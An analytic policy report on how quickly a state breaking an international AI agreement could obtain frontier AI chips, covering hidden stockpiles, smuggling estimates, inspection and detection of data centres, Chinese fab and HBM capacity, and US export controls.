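# Stockpiles versus fabs: how quickly a state that breaks an AI agreement could obtain frontier AI chips

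## What does a state need in order to break out, and who makes it?

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and every leading AI model depends on them. Developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Most proposals for an international agreement to slow or pause AI development rely on controlling these chips, because inspectors can count them and few companies can make good ones. Governments would declare their chips, accept inspections and cap the computing power used for training. No such agreement exists. If one did, a state that chose to break it (a defecting state) would need chips that inspectors couldn't reach. Its breakout time is how long it would take, after deciding to defect, to get the chips and build the forbidden AI.

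### Breakout time, from uranium to chips

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it has the narrower meaning of the time a country needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. For uranium, the usual threshold is 25 kilograms at high enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The time depends on how much uranium a country has already partly enriched and how many centrifuges it can run. An existing stock can make the time much shorter, because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work of getting it to weapons grade. In 2013 Iran held about 200 kilograms of 20 percent material and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges, which put it two to three months from having enough for one bomb.

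The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cut both quantities. It limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which raised its breakout time to about a year. Negotiators liked this measure because it reduced many technical limits to one number. But the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) points out that the one-year figure was based on Iran using its declared facilities, while the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The figure also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. US intelligence put that at about another year, though Iran could have done this work while it was still enriching the uranium.

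Both gaps also exist for AI. Hidden chips are the equivalent of secret centrifuges, and a state that has the chips still has to use them to develop a dangerous model.

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one proposal modelled an AI pause directly on the Iran deal. Negotiators would first decide how much warning the world needs, whereas most pause plans freeze AI at some level of capability or some number of chips. They would then set the permitted models and chips low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least that long to reach dangerous AI, meaning AI that can keep improving itself without people or help someone mount a biological attack. The target is two to three years. Nobody can predict AI progress well, and the margin is meant to ensure that slow-moving governments still have at least a year to act if the estimate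 is wrong. It would be tolerable if a three-year target turned out to be one year, but it might not be if a one-year target turned out to be four months.

The same proposal explains why AI is harder to control than uranium. Iran had no bomb when it signed, whereas AI chips already exist in large numbers and are mostly unmonitored. Each AI model also helps researchers build the next one, so progress speeds up near the danger line, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't help enrich the next kilogram. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing everything at current levels would miss the target. It therefore calls for deleting some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6, and capping chips. These measures can partly substitute for each other, so a stricter limit on chips would make it possible to permit a more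 capable model.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, doubt that breakout time for AI can be estimated firmly. Nuclear inspectors know a state's stocks and centrifuges, so they can estimate its breakout time and use that to set how often they visit. No comparable science links computing power to what an AI model can do. This objection applies much more to the step from chips to capability than to getting the chips, which depends on wafers, machines and shipments that people can count.

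Breakout time also shrinks if chip production continues during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rivals, one six months behind the other, whose computing power doubles every six months. When the pause begins, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later, it would need 5.74 months. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. The inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of research. If that is roughly right, a defecting state with a quarter of its rival's chips does research at half the speed, other things being equal, so a small hidden stock is worth more than its share of the total suggests.

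### Three ways to get the chips

The number of chips a state needs depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the practical rate, 1,000 H100s would exceed that limit in a month, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months. The proposal would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, the common unit for adding up chips of different kinds, together outside a monitored site.

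A state that breaks the agreement can use its hidden stock, meaning chips that existed when the agreement began and that it never declared. It may have bought some of these lawfully and obtained others through smugglers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The state can also keep making chips in the factories, or fabs, that it already runs, or build new fabs, which takes years.

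Hidden chips can all run from the first day, while fabs add new ones gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that a state hides 100,000 chips and its fabs make 10,000 a month. After ten months the fabs have made as many chips as the state hid, but the new chips have done only half as much computation because they have run, on average, for half as long. The two totals are equal after 20 months. By the end of year five, if no chips wear out, the new chips have done three times as much computation as the hidden ones. A government that expects to respond within a year should therefore worry mainly about the stockpile, while one that fears a long contest should worry about the fabs.

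A model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would normally allow sales of AI chips between members but would be stricter about chipmaking equipment. A chip stays useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built up its own supply chain and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many years.

Secrecy limits the choice of route. In a covert breakout, the state hides the violation from inspectors, so it depends mostly on hidden stock and can use only as many chips as it can power and cool without drawing attention. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret fab for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. In an open breakout, the state expels the inspectors and risks sanctions or military strikes. It can then run its fabs at full capacity and take back the declared chips on its own soil, a source that the three routes leave out.

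Koopmanschap and Barten consider those declared chips controllable because, once they are all in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. This works well against cheating under inspection, but it is a weak defence against a government that has just taken over the site.

Writers on verification have mostly studied covert violations; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, does not cover enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is an exception, and compares verifying what chips do with having the chips themselves block forbidden work. Under an agreement that only verifies, either side can defect suddenly but gains little lead, because its rival can respond in kind. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that has secretly learned to remove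 the block can pull ahead while its rival is still working out how to unlock its own chips. This favours verification, provided the other side still has chips it can turn back on and is willing to do so.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. Engineers specify what the chip must do, model its logic, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical blueprint, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Nvidia dominates this step. By Epoch AI's count, it had sold about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and its chips provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Google came second in volume and is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of its TPU chips through its partner Broadcom at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.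 Design would not hold China back, because Huawei already designs the Ascend series and had roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025.

Manufacturing is much more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to one company, TSMC, which has most of its fabs in Taiwan. According to If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. The McKinsey Global Institute counts Samsung as the only other contract manufacturer that makes leading-edge chips at scale. A fab puts 300-millimetre silicon discs, called wafers, through hundreds of steps, repeatedly laying down thin films, printing patterns on them, etching material away, and cleaning and polishing the surface. It then cuts each wafer into individual chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

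AI chips take up little of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Other uses include phones, PCs and networking equipment. A state with an advanced fab that makes phone processors could therefore switch much of the fab's capacity to AI chips, if it had the other parts.

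High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part most likely to run short. It is a stack of memory dies beside the processor, and without it the processor waits for data much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four US designers spent on chip components. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027.

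Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS, and the four US designers take 80 to 85 percent of its output. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, before memory took its place. The scarcest component limits how many AI chips a chipmaker can finish, so a defecting state with plenty of logic dies but no HBM has very few usable chips.

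Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Printing the circuits: EUV and DUV

Fabs depend on lithography machines, which print a circuit by projecting its pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. ASML depends for the optics on the German company Carl Zeiss, which has no rival in making them.

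A fab without EUV can still make advanced chips. The best DUV machines, called immersion tools, can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To get lines 40 nanometres apart, the fab can print and etch half the pattern, then print the other half in the gaps. Finer patterns need more rounds. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone. Names like 7 nm and 5 nm refer to generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

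Every extra round uses machine time and materials, and must align with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Errors compound, so if each of 30 extra steps ruined 1 percent of the dies, the fab would lose about a quarter of them. A state with no EUV machines can accept these drawbacks, and during a breakout it might not care much about cost. The number of immersion tools it owns then becomes one of the main limits on its output.

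### US export controls in late 2026

The United States has used these chokepoints against China for years, but inconsistently. It first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, then restricted advanced AI chips in general in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. It added HBM in December 2024, but Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in that month alone. In April 2025 it extended the controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, but by mid-July the Trump administration had said it would allow those sales again (Fortune, 2025). On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that US companies could sell China high-end chips in exchange for a 25 percent share of the revenue, a decision that FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) criticised as "pay-to-play". Washington still approves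 sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and China could still hold any chips it buys this way when an agreement starts. The US and its allies control EUV machines, but they have not completely banned exports of DUV immersion tools, as the think tank IFP has urged, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Congress may now tighten the rules again. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. As of early December, Congress had not passed the package.

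## How many chips could a state already hold outside monitoring?

Any hidden stock must come from the chips a state owns when the agreement begins. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the leading US cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten draw on the same data for a Chinese total of 1.12 million out of 20.2 million worldwide, or 5.5 percent. They call these units "chips", but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents.

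That count covers Nvidia and AMD chips sold to companies in mainland China, plus Huawei's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it leaves out smuggled chips, so the two estimates can be added together. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 gives a total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, a little over a third of them smuggled. This is about 9 percent of the world total, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI gets separately from customs records.

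Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed at simple arithmetic, but Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do because their software is less mature. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, so the figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents probably overstates what China could do with its chips.

### Counting smuggled chips

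Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that: a US indictment over $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, and Bloomberg's reporting on the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. Both are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

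The other method starts from the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, judging by press reports) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate is 700,000, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the legal cases, to get an estimate of 660,000 with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods go wrong for unrelated reasons, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

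Other estimates are similar, but they add less support than they seem to because they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method for its own grey-market estimate. Trade statistics are better evidence because they come from a separate source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, a gap of $3 billion is about 170,000 H100-equivalents. That makes it hard to believe that smuggling was trivial, but it doesn't establish whether the total was 300,000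 or a million.

Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Chinese companies bought them to use, often in batches of a few hundred, so a government that wanted a secret stock would first have to collect them. Smuggled chips do give a defecting state one advantage, because the manufacturer's sales records don't lead to a Chinese owner.

### Rented chips and stored parts

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. China's share of those is unclear, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know it unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

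Rented chips would add little to a state's capacity for breakout, because their owner can cut off access the same day. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightened access by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A defecting state would lose the rented computing power but keep any model it had already trained with it.

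Stored parts are more useful, because a state that has both processor dies and HBM can package them into new chips later. In 2024 Huawei got around export controls to obtain about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. Chinese firms also bought some 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of that year, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI works out how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026:

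- It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is about 166 million gigabytes.
- Huawei then made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 of the larger 910C with 128 gigabytes each. If a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes, with the same losses, is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

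Smuggled memory also went into the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile unused and raises the figure to 430,000 chips. Epoch AI's totals imply that these would amount to about 340,000 H100-equivalents, half its median estimate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. If so, the parts will have become finished chips before any agreement starts, and inspectors would need to look for those chips. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative, and a government planning to defect could have told Huawei to hold some parts back.

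### How many would inspectors miss?

Published guesses at how many chips would stay hidden range from 10,000 to about 3 million H100-equivalents. The lowest comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the Scher et al. draft agreement. He thinks inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, though he says nobody knows. Even his upper figure is below Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone, so he must expect inspectors to find a substantial share of those.

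The most detailed estimate is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put their chips in data centres that each side can audit, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be tracked down. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 3 million. However, the covert project in the scenario has only about 500,000.

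The group's supplement on covert projects explains most of the difference. It supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China and the United States do their jobs well. China could then get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). That range is an 80 percent interval, and the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore close to the group's pessimistic case, and the scenario's 500,000 is a third of the group's median.

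These numbers are larger than MIRI's mainly because the world has ten times as many chips in the scenario's 2029 as it had at the end of 2025. Applied to the 2025 total, 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips, which is well within MIRI's range. The supplement's percentages are also much lower than the 3 percent of world computing power that smugglers had probably already taken to China. Its range is therefore too low unless US enforcement gets a lot better before the deal or inspectors recover most of the chips smuggled earlier.

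How easily the chips can be found depends heavily on how many are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Satellite images are the main tool. In one test, a program that classifies these images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single analysis with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues say that governments can share electricity records more easily than most intelligence.

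Deliberate concealment makes this much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They use sales data to estimate an upper limit. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide, and the largest hidden cluster could hardly be bigger than that.

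How much computing power a site can hold below 10 megawatts also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's older Ascend chips, which need 170 megawatts. That is about twice the power per H100-equivalent that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so a site using these chips would reach 10 megawatts with about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newest chips do more work per watt, so a site using them could hold more H100-equivalents before reaching 10 megawatts.

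A large stock is also harder to keep secret than any one site. At 10,000 per site, 500,000 H100-equivalents would fill 50 sites. If each site had a 5 percent chance of discovery in a given year, independently of the others, inspectors would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that year. One discovery wouldn't reveal the rest, but it would show the other side that the state was cheating. Inspectors would also have to account for chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were in operation.

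### What a hidden stock could do

The time a training run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips, where each H100 has a practical speed of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a hard limit on training. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others allow up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
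|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 19 days |

The table assumes that all the chips work together on one run, which is optimistic if they are scattered over many sites. Even so, any stock in the published range could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within days, far faster than inspectors could react.

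A state could break the limit without building dangerous AI, though. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago, and the MIRI proposal would let people keep using today's models. The limit is set that low to leave a margin. A covert project would need better algorithms, good data, skilled people and a great many experiments to get from a forbidden training run to a dangerous model. Its rivals did all of that with far more chips. In the Plan A scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development at the start of 2029. Those chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP in seven hours.

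The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point where AI rapidly improves itself, mainly because it would have so little computing power. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would have one two-hundredth of what the world was using for AI research. It could close some of the gap by copying new algorithms, but it couldn't copy chips. The plan therefore holds algorithms back and gets most of its permitted progress from adding chips. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better auditing will have settled whether a covert project exists.

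Gan's illustrative rule, that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, gives a rough check on the decade. A stock of 500,000, one two-hundredth of the chips, would allow about one-fourteenth of the speed, so a year of progress at the old pace would take 14 years. It would take eight years with the supplement's median of 1.5 million and about six with 3 million. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so little more than a year of progress remains. The decade is therefore believable for a stock of 500,000 but doubtful for the larger stocks the same group considers possible.

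Many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and they say more work could improve the analysis considerably. They also say covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when AI is already doing much of the research. Their forecasts have since moved in that direction. In a November 2026 update, the group said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a deal signed in 2028 or 2029 would start too late for planners to rely safely on the decade figure.

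### When the same chips can do more

All these estimates treat a chip as equally useful from year to year, but better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, for example, then after five years 10,000 chips could match in 90 days the result of a training run that would take them 7.9 years today. A stock too small to worry about when the agreement was signed would have become dangerous without growing. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, as the necessary stock shrinks, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail.

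One critic in the discussion of Plan A gives an extreme example of this. By some estimates, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. With algorithms as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million minds, all working on AI research. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody has such algorithms. But the example does show that a hidden stock is safe only while nobody knows how to make algorithms that efficient, and inspectors can't check what people know.

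An agreement could also restrict the research itself, but limits on chips would not be enough to do this. The MIRI researcher cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. His group's agreement would let anyone keep that much unmonitored. He proposes monitoring people as well, and guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. At that rate, the computation needed in the example above would halve every three years, and after five years the 10,000 chips would still need two and a half years for the run.

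That would help a great deal, but the proposal has two weak points. MIRI has no working definition of the research it wants to ban. The researcher's plan also assumes that people, not AI systems, drive AI research, which is less true every month as AI does a growing share of the work at leading labs. A covert project with 500,000 chips could use AI systems to do its research, and watching 500 people would not stop this.

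Plan A would make new ideas public so that neither side falls behind, while some critics want to stop researchers from sharing them. But one critic's proposal to put US and Chinese officials in each other's labs would let both governments learn of any breakthrough, and either could then try it on hidden chips.

MIRI's other reply is that chips wear out, so a hidden stock shrinks if nobody can add to it. It knows of no good estimate of how fast. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 59 percent would be left after five years, but algorithms that halved the computation needed every year would have made each one 32 times as useful. Half the chips would have to fail every year to offset that gain. Wear therefore only matters much if restrictions on research have already made algorithmic progress very slow.

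Governments could also destroy declared chips or stop making new ones. This would make an open breakout take longer, because a state can't seize chips that have been destroyed or were never made. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for building up a huge stock of monitored chips, which he compares to dry tinder. A participant in the Plan A discussion thinks heavy restrictions on the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving.

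Destroying declared chips makes a covert breakout more dangerous, because any hidden stock becomes a larger share of what remains. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is 0.25% of 200 million. If governments cut the declared total to 4.5 million, the same hidden stock would be a tenth of all the chips in the world, and its owner could have a real lead over everyone who had complied. Plan A accepts the risk of keeping a large declared stock so that covert projects stay relatively small. A government that is more afraid of the other side seizing its data centres would choose to destroy the chips, and would then have to be much surer that inspectors had found nearly all of them.

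## How many AI chips could China make in the fabs it already has?

A state that hides no chips can still break out if it has working fabs. Unless the agreement closes them, these fabs keep running under inspection. When the state expels the inspectors, it already has trained engineers, tuned machines and thousands of half-finished wafers. The other side knows where the fabs are and roughly what they can make, but it also needs to know how many chips they could produce each month before anyone stopped them.

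### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC is China's main source of advanced processors and, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, the country's only 7 nm-class foundry, or contract chipmaker. It has no EUV machines, so it uses DUV to print each fine layer in several rounds. Its 7 nm process is called N+2. The newer N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) covers a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, which found that its circuits were denser than before but that it was much less efficient than foreign rivals.

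The extra rounds take time. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC takes about three months for a similar process.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they consider this conservative. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column that gives few sources, reports a target of 70,000 wafers a month for SMIC's N+2 process alone by the end of 2026. It also reports that the yield had only just passed 50 percent in 2025.

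The same column gives Huawei 43 percent of N+2 capacity under a five-year contract and Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, 9 to 11 percent. These shares are rough at best, because the column also gives Huawei 15,000 wafers a month, which is only 21 percent of 70,000. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies competing for this capacity. Cambricon alone wanted to make half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter. A government that wanted more AI chips would have to take wafers from other customers.

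### The smallest of three limits

The number of AI chips a country can finish in a month is the smallest of these three numbers:

- working processor dies, divided by the dies each chip needs;
- HBM stacks, divided by the stacks each chip needs;
- the number of chips that the packaging lines can assemble.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, needs two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size. Suppose Huawei gets 15,000 wafers a month and half the dies work. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Packaging capacity is harder to estimate, but Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output includes 750,000 chips with HBM. If that is right, the packaging lines can handle at least 62,500 chips a month.

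| Limit | Supply a month | Needed per chip | Chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 600,000 | 2 | 300,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM stacks | 167,000 | 8 | 21,000 |
| Packaging | at least 62,500 | 1 | at least 62,500 |

Memory is by far the tightest limit. A 50 percent yield is optimistic for such a large die, but even at 20 percent, SMIC would make enough dies for 120,000 chips.

A 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents, so 21,000 a month is roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI more recently estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply memory for 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, or 20,000 a month. That is only 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, because the 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100. Huawei gave it smaller dies than the 910C, probably to improve the yield.

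Nvidia should ship about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month in 2026, over a hundred times the 17,000 that China could make. At 17,000 a month, China would need almost two and a half years to match the MIRI researcher's upper figure for hidden chips, 500,000 H100-equivalents, and more than seven years to match the AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million.

Huawei's actual output in 2026 is much higher than this. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents (73,000 H100-equivalents a month). But about a third of those 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half are 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM.

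### Getting round the memory shortage

CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory Nvidia used in its H200, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that in October the company was preparing for regular production, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked. At that yield, CXMT is still a long way from volume production, though the consultancy Futurum argues in *Escape Velocity* that China is only one product cycle behind on HBM, which may be true of the technology.

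Huawei also says it has its own memory, which it developed with CXMT. Downing (2026) noted in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named its supplier (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei may be exaggerating when it calls this memory HBM. In photographs of what seems to be a 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor to be true HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary low-power memory that CXMT already makes in bulk.

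The supply of HBM could grow quickly if CXMT converts existing lines. It plans to move 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM3, according to Digital Today. If each wafer holds about 500 memory dies, each stack takes eight, and a quarter of the stacks work, CXMT would make over 900,000 stacks a month. That is enough for about 117,000 910Cs, more than five times the figure in the table, and packaging might then become the limit. But this estimate is based on a plan, and a year earlier Patel and colleagues found that CXMT hadn't installed the equipment for the conversion. Stacking and assembly may also limit supply even when the memory dies are good, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Still, HBM supply is the input that could change the answer most within a year or two.

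The 950PR avoids the problem by using slower memory. It has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, so it is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. Patel and colleagues think such memory is unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning. SMIC's capacity could well limit production of the 950PR. TMTPost's column says SMIC can make 2.6 million AI chips a year for all its customers, against demand for 4.2 million. SMIC's output would then be 217,000 a month, which is less than the table's figure for Huawei alone but still ten times the number of chips that Chinese HBM can support. Both accounts of the bottleneck can therefore be right, because memory limits production of the chips that are good for training while processor dies limit production of the rest.

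### Is China catching up?

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that China's AI chip output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 percent of US production. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, used IFP's numbers when urging the Senate to tighten export controls. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he compares the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips from Huawei with the equivalent of 6.89 million from the United States.

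Epoch AI's figure is nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Most of the difference from IFP's figure probably comes from the 950PR. IFP assumed that the supply of HBM would limit Huawei, but the 950PR doesn't need HBM. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's figure falls to about 2 percent. IFP's figure is therefore more useful if slow-memory chips are nearly useless for frontier AI.

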